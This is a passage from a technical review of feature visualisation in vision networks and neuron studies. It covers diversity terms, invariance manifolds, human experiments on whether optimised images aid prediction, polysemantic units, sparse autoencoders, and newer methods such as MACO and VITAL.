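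They tested the idea with new images. When they filled the whole receptive field with pieces of an optimised texture, the neurons responded 31% as strongly as they did to the original varied images. When they kept the fixed part and changed the texture only in the other part, the neurons responded 86% as strongly. Removing either part from the most exciting input also weakened the response, to 74% without the fixed part and 33% without the variable part.

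In about three-quarters of the neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. The model predicted that photographs of birds would activate the neurons most when the edge of the bird lined up with the boundary between the two parts, which suggests that these neurons may help to separate objects from their backgrounds.

Ding and colleagues also used the diversity index to study wiring in MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from mouse visual cortex with a map of its synapses made by electron microscopy. A neuron tended to have a higher diversity index than the neurons that sent signals to it, as expected if invariance builds up from one neuron to the next. The average increase was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting. The difference is small, and all the connected pairs start from just 19 neurons.

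### From separate images to a continuous curve

A set of 20 images doesn't show how one image changes into another. Blending two of them may not work, because two Gabor patches with opposite phases average to plain grey, which doesn't activate a complex cell. To turn one patch into the other while keeping the response high, the image has to pass through the phases in between.

Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, trained a small network to draw the whole range of images that strongly activate a neuron. The network takes a pixel's position and a number z, and outputs that pixel's brightness. Running it for every pixel with z fixed gives one image, and changing z gradually gives a continuous series. The resulting curve or surface of images is called an invariance manifold.

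For each value of z, training maximises

a(z) / a_best + c · log(N / F)

The first part is the neuron's predicted response as a fraction of its best response, and c sets the weight of the second part. N averages exp(s/τ) over pairs of images with nearby values of z, where s is the cosine similarity between the two images' pixels and τ is a constant called the temperature. F is the same average over pairs with distant values of z. The objective therefore rewards similarity between neighbours and difference between images far apart on the curve.

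The exponential makes this term behave more like the smallest distance than the average distance. Suppose an image has two distant partners, one identical to it and the other its exact opposite. The similarities are 1 and −1, which average to 0. Two perpendicular partners also give an average of 0. With τ = 0.3, however, F is 14.0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the second scores much better under the objective. Lowering the temperature increases the influence of the most similar distant partner.

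Baroni and colleagues tested the method on artificial neurons. When z was an angle, so that the series returned to its starting point, the network recovered the full circle of phases for a complex cell almost perfectly. When z ran along a line, the diversity term treated the two ends as distant and pushed them apart, so the network learned only part of the circle. For neurons that tolerated changes in both phase and orientation, they made z a pair of numbers. When they did the same for a simple cell, the network drew the same image for every pair, so the pressure for diversity did not create differences for a cell without invariance.

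They then applied the method to a model trained on 458 V1 neurons from two macaques and found nearly exact phase invariance for selected neurons. Ding and colleagues later used a version of the method on their mouse data, and the images closely resembled those from their own objective, which enforces diversity quite differently.

Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, extended the method to compare neurons. Two complex cells may have the same invariance but prefer stripes at different positions and angles. After learning the images for one neuron, the algorithm moves, rotates, stretches or skews the whole series to activate a second neuron as strongly as possible. If it succeeds, the second neuron tolerates at least the same changes as the first.

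The comparison can give different results in the two directions. A simple cell's preferred patch activates a complex cell at the right position and orientation, but most of a complex cell's patches do not activate a simple cell. Bashiri and colleagues grouped neurons by these results and recovered the correct cell types in simulations. In a model of macaque V1, they found groups of simple and complex cells, as well as other groups. These other groups weaken the 2018 conclusion that V1 has no other major invariances.

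All of these methods need a model whose gradients they can follow, and errors in the model can end up in the images. Tausani and colleagues developed a search for invariances that doesn't use gradients, so it can also work with neurons whose internal workings are inaccessible.

### The strongest response and the clearest image

The 2026 study by Bladon and Bent illustrates that activation is only a rough guide to which image to show. They used no diversity term, only the random restarts described in the first section. They maximised the predicted activity of one region minus the average over the rest of the roughly 20,000 cortical points that TRIBE v2 covers, because maximising the region alone tended to activate many regions at once.

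For the face area, the run with the highest activation did not clearly produce the most face-like image. The clearest face, with a well-defined eye, brow, nose and mouth, had a lower activation. Bladon and Bent therefore recommend looking at several runs and choosing a representative image by eye instead of automatically taking the one with the highest activation.

Someone who follows this advice and expects a face area to prefer faces will probably choose the image that looks most like a face, and the choice will then seem to confirm the expectation. Showing all the images with their activations would reduce that risk. The evidence is also limited to a few images for one region, and only the two researchers judged how recognisable they were.

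High activation does not guarantee that an image is specific to its target either. The image optimised for V3, an early visual area, had a predicted activation of 0.179 in V3 but 0.251 in the neighbouring area V4. In 61 neurons from one mouse, Ding and colleagues found that the varied images activated their intended neurons more than they activated the others.

Keeping activation high also does not remove the need for a regulariser, as a comparison of colour and greyscale images shows. For the face area, the best greyscale image reached an activation of 0.339 and a colour version reached 0.343. The colour image still contained a face, but a pink and teal pattern of fine detail covered it, which Bladon and Bent attribute to the optimiser exploiting the model. A threshold of 85% or 90% would accept both images.

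## Whether optimised images help people predict a network's responses

Most of the researchers discussed so far judged their optimised images by eye or by how strongly the images activated the unit. A stricter test is to show the images to people and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to a new picture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of networks, defines the usefulness of an explanation in this way:

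utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people are right 60% of the time without any images and 67% of the time with them, the utility is 0.07.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether optimised images help people predict the responses of GoogLeNet's hidden channels. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that gave it a very low activation, and had to pick the one that activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. Participants also saw reference images for the same channel, usually nine with very high activations and nine with very low ones. These were either photographs or images optimised with the 2017 method,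 and some trials had no reference images.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took the test on 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with optimised images, 92% with photographs, and close to half of the time with no reference images. The optimised images therefore helped people predict the channels' responses, but the photographs, which the team had included only as a baseline, helped more. Participants also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and felt more confident. Results were only slightly better for the nine channels that the team had hand-picked because they looked easy to interpret.

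The task favours photographs in one respect, because participants can choose correctly even when they mistake what a unit detects. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that detects feathers. The photographs that most strongly activate it probably all show birds, so a participant who thinks it detects birds will still correctly pick the photograph with a bird in it. The task therefore doesn't test whether people can separate what causes the unit to respond from what accompanies that cause. Olah and colleagues consider this separation the main advantage of optimisation. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to show how a unit behaves on natural images. That is a fair defence of the task as a test of prediction, but not as a test of causal understanding.

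### Nine images instead of one

A second experiment, with 10 experts and 13 lay people, used 80 channels and varied the number of reference images. Expertise made no significant difference, but the number of images did:

| Reference images | Optimised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One with high activation | 64% | 73% |
| Nine with high activation and nine with low activation | 72% | 91% |

The eight points that optimised images gained cannot be attributed to the diversity term, because going from one image to nine changed both the number of images and how they were made. Borowski and colleagues added the term whenever they generated several images of the same kind, but a single image has nothing to differ from. The second row of the table also adds images with low activations. Photographs gained 18 points without a diversity term, although they vary naturally.

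The diversity term may even have made some channels harder to understand. Borowski and colleagues found that the difficult channels often had reference images that differed a lot from one another. For one channel in mixed4d, only four of ten participants answered correctly with optimised images, while nine did with photographs. For a channel in mixed5b, the numbers were reversed. For one channel in an early layer, the photographs clearly showed stripes in a particular direction, but the stripes in the optimised images seemed to run at random. They suggest in a footnote that the diversity term may have contributed to such poor images, along with settings that nobody had adjusted for the layer.

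This is plausible, because participants have to work out what the nine images have in common. Making the images more diverse removes accidental similarities but can also add distracting differences. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only ten answers per channel.

### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that tests whether people understand what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, one with a square patch where it reduced the activation most and the other with the patch where it reduced the activation least. Participants saw nine reference images and had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel detects feathers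 should expect a patch over the feathers to reduce the activation more than a patch over the beak.

The team tested 18 channels, with 50 online participants in each of five conditions. The optimised images came in sets of nine, made with the diversity term. Accuracy was 67% with optimised images, 66% to 67% with photographs and the other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. The utility of the optimised images was therefore about 0.07. A rule that uses no reference images, choosing the copy whose main object is less covered, was right 63% of the time.

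These results count against the claim that optimised images help people understand causes better than photographs do, but they aren't conclusive, because the task can detect only large effects. Each patch was 40% as wide and 40% as high as the image, so it could cover a dog's eyes and muzzle together. Participants therefore couldn't show that they knew which of the two mattered, the kind of distinction the diverse images revealed for the fur unit. Even the two researchers who designed the task did only one to six points better than the online participants.

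The experiment also tested the common advice to look at optimised images and photographs together. One group saw five photographs and four optimised images and did no better than the groups that saw only one kind. But participants typically spent between four and nine seconds on a trial and could not test their ideas on further images the way Olah and colleagues do.

To check that online participants gave reliable answers, the team also repeated the earlier two-photograph task with 260 online participants on nine of the original channels. Accuracy was 65% with optimised images and 84% with photographs, a wider gap than in the laboratory.

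### Newer networks and harder photographs

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues extended the two-photograph task to nine networks, with 84 randomly chosen units from each and at least 63 online participants for each network and kind of reference image. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Optimised images helped less than photographs for all seven networks tested with them. The other two were vision transformers, for which there is no generally accepted way to make such images. None of the newer or larger networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Optimised images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but still less helpful than photographs.

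The team found that no single diversity weight suited every network, and that the best weight could differ even between two units in the same layer. So for each unit, they looked for the largest weight at which the optimised images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. They started at a weight of 1 and multiplied it by ten until the images failed this test, then narrowed the range between the last weight that passed and the one that failed in six steps.

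This rule can allow a much larger loss of activation than the one Cadena and colleagues used, which limited the average loss to a tenth. In Borowski and colleagues' GoogLeNet experiments, optimised images activated channels about ten times as strongly as the top photographs, so a diversity term could remove nine-tenths of the activation and still satisfy the 2023 rule. The resulting images may be very varied but also contain more content that the unit hardly responds to.

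For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder by choosing pairs of photographs that produced less extreme activations. Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance. Accuracy also fell sharply when the references were photographs.

Facets that the reference images leave out could explain part of this drop. The team rejected a similar objection, that the new photographs might reflect a different kind of behaviour from the reference images, because the distribution of each unit's activations had a single smooth peak. But a unit with separate facets can also have a single peak. If it outputs the larger of two detectors' responses, as in the earlier toy example, photographs of both facets can produce the same range of activations. A diversity term is meant to reveal neglected facets, yet optimised images made with one were almost no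 help here.

The main results, with nine images of high activation in each set, are as follows:

| Experiment | Participants | Units | No references | Optimised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | 45 | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 23 | 80 | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, repeat of the photograph task | 130 per condition | 9 | Not tested | 65% | 84% |
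| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, covered photographs | 50 per condition | 18 | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | At least 63 per network and condition | 84 per network | Not tested | Lower than photographs | About 80% |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the diversity term. Doing so would require showing two groups of participants the same number of optimised images for the same units, with one group seeing images made using the term and the other seeing images from separate random starts. The difference in accuracy would measure how much the term helps. A third group shown a single image would show how much of any improvement comes from the number of images alone.

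### Tests without participants

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, devised a check that requires no human judgement. If an optimised image shows how a network recognises cats, they argue, it should activate much the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. They tested this on class logits in GoogLeNet, because the correct class for each logit is known. At every layer, they measured how similarly two inputs rank the units by activation, and converted the result to a score:

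score = (s_optimised − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_optimised is the similarity between an optimised image and photographs of its class, s_same is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and s_different is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For example, values of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.40 give a score of 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. The score is 1 when the optimised image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another, and 0 when it is only as similar to them as photographs of another class are.

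The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. At most layers, a photograph of a cat had about as much in common with an optimised image of a cat as with a photograph of a pizza. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Differences in the earliest layers might be harmless, since an optimised image need not have natural colours or textures. The low scores in the middle layers are more serious, because these layers are supposed to detect parts of objects.

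The check cannot show whether a diversity term improves coverage, because it averages similarities. Suppose half the photographs of a class show one facet and half show another, and that similarity is 1 within a facet and 0 between facets. An optimised image of either facet has an average similarity of 0.5 to the photographs, and so does a pair of images that covers both. A better measure of coverage would average each photograph's similarity to the closest optimised image in the set. The single image would then score 0.5 and the pair would score 1.

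Other automated measures rate the units themselves. They could save money on human testing. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. The researchers released their participants' answers so that others could develop an automated substitute, and they tried two simple predictors. Neither units that activated in one small area of an image nor units that activated rarely were reliably easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2024 workshop paper by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel on measuring interpretability without human participants.

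*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts examples of what a unit detects into representations of their meaning. It uses these to score, among other things, how clear the examples' common theme is and whether they have several distinct meanings. The researchers compared the scores with human judgements in user studies. However, a clarity score could penalise the variety that a diversity term is meant to produce. Nine similar pictures of a dog's head have a more obvious theme than nine varied pictures of fur, even if the unit detects fur. Human studies continue, including one for VITAL, a newer visualisation method.

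### What a set of peaks can establish

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how accurately someone could predict a unit's response to other images if feature visualisation worked perfectly. They treat the unit as a function f that gives every image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume the visualisation supplies the images with the highest and lowest activations, together with those two values.

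Guessing halfway between the minimum and maximum activation is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error, even if the function being predicted is known to be a neural network. No method can guarantee correctly identifying whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, either.

A function with a single input, such as the brightness of one pixel, shows why. Suppose its output is 0 at the darkest value and 1 at the brightest, and never falls as brightness increases. It might rise almost to 1 just above the darkest value, or stay near 0 until just below the brightest. Both versions have the same extremes, but at medium brightness the first is close to 1 and the second is close to 0.

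If the function is a straight line, its two ends determine everything in between. This is no longer true with two inputs. For example, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are both lowest when the two inputs are 0 and highest when they are both 1. But when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

These worst-case proofs show that optimised images aren't guaranteed to be informative. They don't contradict the human experiments, in which participants reached 82% accuracy on extreme photographs, showing that the images can be informative about real units. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

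These limits also apply to varied sets of images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two functions can share the same five or ten local peaks and still behave very differently close to them. We therefore cannot use a varied set alone to tell separate facets from a continuous invariance, as with the curved patterns in *Feature Visualization*. Measuring the activation of images between two members of the set would answer the question only for the path tested.

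A more varied set of optimised images can guarantee more about a network's responses when there is a known limit on how quickly activation changes. If activation can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, every image within one unit of an image with an activation of 1 must have an activation of at least 0.9. Spacing the optimised images farther apart extends this guarantee to more of the image space. This helps little with ordinary image classifiers, because adversarial examples show that tiny changes to an image can have large effects.

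But some claims don't require predictions about every image. One strongly activating image without eyes is enough to show that the fur unit doesn't need them, and a varied set makes such an image easier to find. The claim that the unit responds to fur in general is much harder to establish, because it covers images that nobody has tested. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualisation to explore ideas rather than to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods, including looking at photographs from the dataset.

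## One concept with several appearances, or several unrelated concepts

The diverse images for unit 9 of mixed5a all showed balls. Those for unit 55 of mixed4e, the seventh of GoogLeNet's nine main blocks, showed cats, foxes and cars, which no single word describes. *Feature Visualization* includes unit 55 among neurons that "represent strange mixtures of ideas", and suggests that single neurons may not be the right parts of a network to interpret.

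In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. They list cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars for unit 55. The 2017 list includes foxes but not legs, so a few varied images may not show everything a unit responds to. They reject the idea that the unit detects something subtle that cats and cars share, because its optimised images show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Eyes and headlights are both pairs of shiny discs, but that similarity would not explain the legs.

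A unit can have dissimilar facets without being polysemantic. Olah and colleagues also found units in GoogLeNet that respond to dog heads facing either way. Over three layers, two mirrored pathways detect left-facing and right-facing heads and inhibit each other, and later units respond to both. The glossary of *Zoom In* calls both kinds of unit multifaceted, but uses "polysemantic" only for those whose facets are unrelated.

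### More features than units

Polysemantic units seem to result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. Olah and colleagues found a car detector in mixed4c that responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixture does not come from a failure to separate them. Olah and colleagues believe that superposition frees units for more important tasks, and that it works as long as the features that share a unit rarely occur together.

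Two units are enough to store three features. Suppose their activations (a, b) are (1, 0) for a dog, (0, 1) for a cat and (1, 1) for a car. A later layer can then detect dogs with relu(a − b), cats with relu(b − a) and cars with relu(a + b − 1). Each formula gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other two. The scheme fails if a dog and a cat appear together, because they also produce (1, 1), which the later layer detects as a car. Varied images for the first unit would show dogs and cars, although the later layer can still distinguish them.

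### A penalty that ignores meaning

The diversity term penalises images with similar Gram matrices, but a Gram matrix does not encode whether two objects belong to the same concept. Suppose a football and a golf ball activate one unit at 10 and 9, with a similarity of 0.4, and a cat and a car have the same activations and similarity for another unit. By the scoring rule used earlier, both pairs score 19 − 0.8w at any diversity weight w, so the optimiser's objective does not distinguish between them.

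Low similarity doesn't mean that concepts are unrelated either. A storefront and a row of produce look very different but belong to the same ImageNet class, while a cat's leg and a fox's face are both furry. Similarly, the two detectors in the toy unit relu(u·x) + relu(v·x) could respond to two views of a dog's head or to a dog and a car, and optimisation would behave the same way in both cases.

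Stray eyes in a visualisation can also make a unit look polysemantic when it isn't. Erasing them would reveal the error, but it cannot show whether two kinds of content that both activate the unit are related.

### The turtle and the scuba diver

A single optimised image can raise the same question. Using multifaceted feature visualisation, which starts from averaged photographs and has no diversity term, Nguyen and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet's fc6 layer whose image looked like a combination of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the unit most included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so they suggested that it might detect "something underwater". On that interpretation, the unit represents one abstract concept with several appearances. They also considered that their clusters might be impure, and that more clusters would have separated the turtles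 from the divers.

The supplement by Nguyen and colleagues makes the underwater interpretation less certain. The unit also responded to bells, human faces and trucks. Optimisation that started from an average of faces or automobiles still produced something like a turtle with goggles. They also made heat maps of the pixels that contributed most to the activation. These highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels. The unit may therefore respond to a rounded outline that vaguely resembles goggles, whether or not the scene is underwater. It may also be a small part of a pattern spread over many units, with no clear meaning of its own.

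The bells and trucks are weaker evidence than the turtles, because they came from clusters of the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated the unit most. That cut-off is loose because ImageNet's validation set has about 50 photographs of each class. The top 1,000 for the "ostrich" logit must therefore include about 950 without ostriches, even if the logit detects ostriches perfectly.

An experiment could distinguish between the two main explanations by comparing the unit's activation on a goggle-shaped outline drawn on a blank background with its activation on an underwater photograph that contains no such outline. Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors in a similar way, using artificial images of curves that varied in orientation and curvature.

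### Grouping photographs by cause

Clustering the photographs that activate a unit can show whether they fall into separate groups. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took the 100 images that most activated a unit and clustered them by their activations. Unit 35's images formed separate clusters and showed apples, sports and, in three cases, a net-like pattern. Unit 16's images formed a single cluster. The researchers then calculated a concept vector, a direction that combines many units, from each cluster. Visualising unit 35 itself gave no interpretable picture, but visualising its two concept vectors gave pictures closer to the separate kinds of image.

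A layer's activations reflect everything in a photograph, including things that the unit ignores. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, describe a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Clustering by activations exaggerated the differences between its photographs when they also contained aeroplanes or boats. Dreyer and colleagues therefore grouped photographs by what caused the unit to activate. For each photograph, they calculated how much each unit i in the layer below contributed to the activation of unit k:

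R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i

Suppose a unit receives input from a whisker detector and a headlight detector, each with a weight of 1.5. A cat that activates only the whisker detector, at 2, gives the contributions (3, 0), and a car that activates only the headlight detector, at 2, gives (0, 3). The unit's activation is 3 in both cases, but the two contribution vectors are perpendicular, so a clustering algorithm can easily separate them.

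Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to the layer before the class logits in three ResNet networks. It split one unit into hairy dogs and mazes, another into lipstick and boars, and a third into white spots on dark, round objects and white spots on birds' wings. The researchers judged the clusters with CLIP, a network that gives similar representations to images with similar content. By this measure, grouping by cause gave cleaner clusters than grouping by activations, but they did not have people judge the clusters.

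They also had to choose the number of clusters. *DUNE* (2026) uses the same kind of contributions but groups them with HDBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters from the data. This partly addresses the question that Nguyen and colleagues left open in 2016, although the user must still set a minimum cluster size.

Finding separate causes doesn't establish that a unit is polysemantic. The dog-head unit also has two separate causes, one for each direction, so the method might split it as cleanly as a unit for cats and cars. Two further checks would help:

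- Researchers can trace the causes further back. Both dog-head pathways combine eyes, snouts and fur, while whiskers and headlights have no such parts in common.
- They can examine how later layers use the unit. If those layers treat heads facing left and right alike, the unit works as a detector for one concept. If they separate cats from cars again, the two concepts probably share the unit only to save space.

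### Splitting activations into features

If a network spreads its features over many units, researchers can look for the features directly. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ over i of f_i(x) · d_i

Here b is a constant, d_i is the direction that represents feature i, and f_i(x) is how active that feature is. Training usually penalises the total activation of the features, so that only a few are active at once. In the example with two units, an autoencoder could learn one direction each for dogs, cats and cars, which would separate the dogs and cars that the first unit mixes.

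In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of GoogLeNet. One unit in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder decomposed it mainly into three features: two that each responded to one orientation, and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose.

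This fits the idea that the unit combines two separate features, but also shows that the split depends on the strength of the penalty. An autoencoder can also split related features. Another unit in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the autoencoder appeared to divide it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

Gorton describes the paper as a very early report based on examples. Its preliminary test on mixed4e measured how features spread over the layer's parallel branches, but the results don't show how unit 55 splits. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues the work on branches and reports examples of superposition across layers.

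### Optimised images of autoencoder features

Researchers can use activation maximisation on an autoencoder feature as they would on a unit, because the gradient passes through the autoencoder to the image. Gorton did this for her features and checked the results against photographs from ten levels of activation, between zero and the highest observed. Sampling all ten levels is more likely to reveal a second meaning that activates the feature only moderately.

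*SALVE* trained an autoencoder on the 512 numbers from which ResNet-18 computes its class logits. Optimisation for its "golf ball" feature began with noise, then produced circular shapes and finally objects with a golf ball's texture. The objective had no diversity term, so the result does not show what else might activate the feature. *SALVE*'s features can also have meaningful negative values, but maximising a feature shows only what its positive values represent.

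Photographs revealed more variety in the "Tower Feature" in *SALVE*, which often activated for both churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. We could count these as two facets because they are different kinds of object, or as one concept because they share a shape. Suppressing the feature reduced the network's accuracy on petrol pumps but left its accuracy on churches largely unchanged, probably because the network can also recognise churches from details such as steeples and stained glass.

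In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied the technique to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images by removing noise over many steps. A feature can be active at different steps for different reasons. For each feature, they chose up to three activity peaks (the steps at which it was most often among the strongest) and optimised separately for each peak. They used five random seeds and started from images that the model had generated with the feature boosted. When they started from random noise instead, the results were still noise.

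For one feature, optimisation produced human figures across seeds at two of its three activity peaks. At the third, the images stayed plain and resembled the starting image. The activation there reached only 1.8, compared with 3.4 and 6.7 at the other two, so the optimisation may have failed, and the plain images do not necessarily show that the feature has a second meaning.

For another feature, the optimised images showed diagonal strokes at every peak. The dataset examples that activated it shared no object or texture, only a diagonal composition. Someone who saw only those examples might have concluded that the feature was polysemantic, but the optimised images revealed the shared diagonal.

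Szokalski and Modrzejewski also optimised the layer's original channels for comparison. Channel 25 produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, so they regarded the channel as polysemantic. But its dataset examples were all animals, including dogs, cats and bears, so it could equally be an animal detector with several facets. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the autoencoder, because they tuned the regularisers and the strength of the boost separately for channels and features.

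This study did not use a diversity term either, so variety could come only from different seeds, steps and settings. Agreement between seeds is weak evidence that a feature has one facet, because restarts often converge even when a unit has a broad invariance. The model had also boosted the same feature in all the starting images, so they were alike in that respect. Szokalski and Modrzejewski acknowledge that individual features may still be multifaceted. For example, one feature produced a muddy, crowd-like texture under weak regularisation but cables under stronger regularisation, and only the cables matched its dataset examples.

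A diversity term would test such features more thoroughly. If an autoencoder had separated cats from cars, the images for its cat feature should vary in pose, colour or setting but contain no cars. The diagonal feature would be harder to judge, because its images could show unrelated objects, and a person would still have to notice the diagonal.

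## Named facets and samples from a natural-image distribution, 2021 to 2026

Researchers can also get a varied set of images without penalising similarity. If they suspect that a unit responds to both faces and written words, they can generate one image of each. Other methods tie each image to different photographs, or sample images from a model of natural images.

### Choosing the facet in advance

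CLIP, the network that Dreyer and colleagues used to judge their clusters, learned to match images from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder. Many units there respond to several forms, or facets, of one subject. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". Ordinary optimisation tends to blend these facets or show only one.

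Their remedy, faceted feature visualisation, starts with a collection of images on a theme, such as faces. The researcher trains a linear probe on one of the network's earlier layers. The probe is a list of weights, w, and the weighted sum of the layer's activations is high for themed images and low for ordinary ones. Let g(x) be the activations of that layer and f the rest of the calculation, so that f(g(x)) is the unit's activation. The algorithm then maximises

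f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Each entry in the bracket is an activation times the unit's gradient with respect to that activation. Dreyer and colleagues later used the same measure of contribution for clustering.

If f is linear near the current image and has no constant term, these contributions c_i add up to the unit's activation. The objective then becomes Σ (1 + w_i)·c_i, so the theme reweights whatever already activates the unit. Suppose a smile detector and a detector for the word "joy" each contribute 4 to a happiness unit. With probe weights of 0.5 and −0.5 respectively, they count as 6 and 2. A beard detector with a high probe weight adds nothing if it doesn't contribute to the unit's activation.

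The simpler bonus wᵀg(x) would reward beards too. Goh and colleagues tried it and got far worse images, which they attribute to the missing filter. They report that the filter also dramatically improved the diversity term when they compared images by contributions instead of raw activations. That would address a weakness of the 2017 version, which treats all of a layer's channels alike, but *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives no measurements of the improvement.

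The facets in the article include faces, poses, architecture, indoor scenes and nature. For units that respond to emotions, the face facet showed smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock. Named facets make units easy to compare because a researcher can look at the same facet of each one, whereas a diversity term doesn't guarantee that any image in the set will contain a face.

The drawback of named facets is that researchers can only ask for those they have thought of. An early visualisation of a unit for South Africa contained the word "Imbewu", which the researchers then learned was the title of a South African television drama. A text facet could reveal such an unexpected word, but a list containing only faces and landscapes would miss it. Another unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, apparently because of their similar spelling, which would be hard to discover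 from pictures of faces or buildings.

The method also returns an image for every theme on the list, even if the theme is not a real facet of the unit. A large probe weight can turn a minor contribution into the image's main subject. The unit's activation without the bonus is therefore worth reporting beside each image.

### Fixing the strength of every frequency

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In 2017, Olah and colleagues optimised images in this form and boosted the low frequencies. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that this method fails on modern networks, and that adding more random transformations does not fix it. The images it produced for a vision transformer had much more high-frequency content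 than photographs do. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes and optimises only the phases:

φ* = argmax over φ of E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))]

Here r is the average magnitude of each wave over a set of natural images such as ImageNet, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The transformation τ crops the image at random and adds noise, and E averages over these transformations. The optimiser can shift each wave but cannot strengthen it, so high-frequency noise cannot build up and there is no penalty weight to tune. Fel and colleagues left the phases free because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

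The constraint probably reduces variety somewhat. A ball on a plain background has less fine detail than a field of grass, yet MACO gives both the same magnitudes. Its objective also doesn't reward differences between images. A researcher can repeat the optimisation from other random phases, but the runs may converge, as with other methods. Fel and colleagues also used a separate method to split classes into concepts, which are directions in a layer's activations, and visualised each concept. They published the most important concepts of all 1,000 ImageNet classes for a ResNet-50.

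### Matching the statistics of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximisation with distribution matching. Its algorithm collects 50 reference photographs and changes an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as the photographs' activations. The references are random photographs of the class when visualising a class logit, and the photograph patches that activate the unit most when visualising a hidden unit.

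The comparison works channel by channel. Suppose a channel has activations (0.2, 3, 0, 1) at four positions in the image. In two reference photographs, its sorted activations are (0, 0, 1, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 5), which average to (0, 1, 2, 5). The algorithm matches values by rank, so the highest activation in the image, 3, gets the target 5, and the next highest, 1, gets 2. The targets for the four positions are (1, 5, 0, 2), and the mean squared error is 1.41. Gradient descent then lowers the sum of these errors over channels and layers, together with small penalties for noise.

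Like a Gram matrix, this loss ignores where a pattern appears. Unlike the cosine similarity of two Gram matrices, it depends on the number of objects, because a second ball, for example, adds more high activations. That discourages the repetition of one motif that is common in optimised images. But the loss doesn't capture which channels are active at the same place, so an object's parts can end up wrongly assembled. Görgün and colleagues attribute the unrealistic structure of their Persian cat visualisation to this missing local detail.

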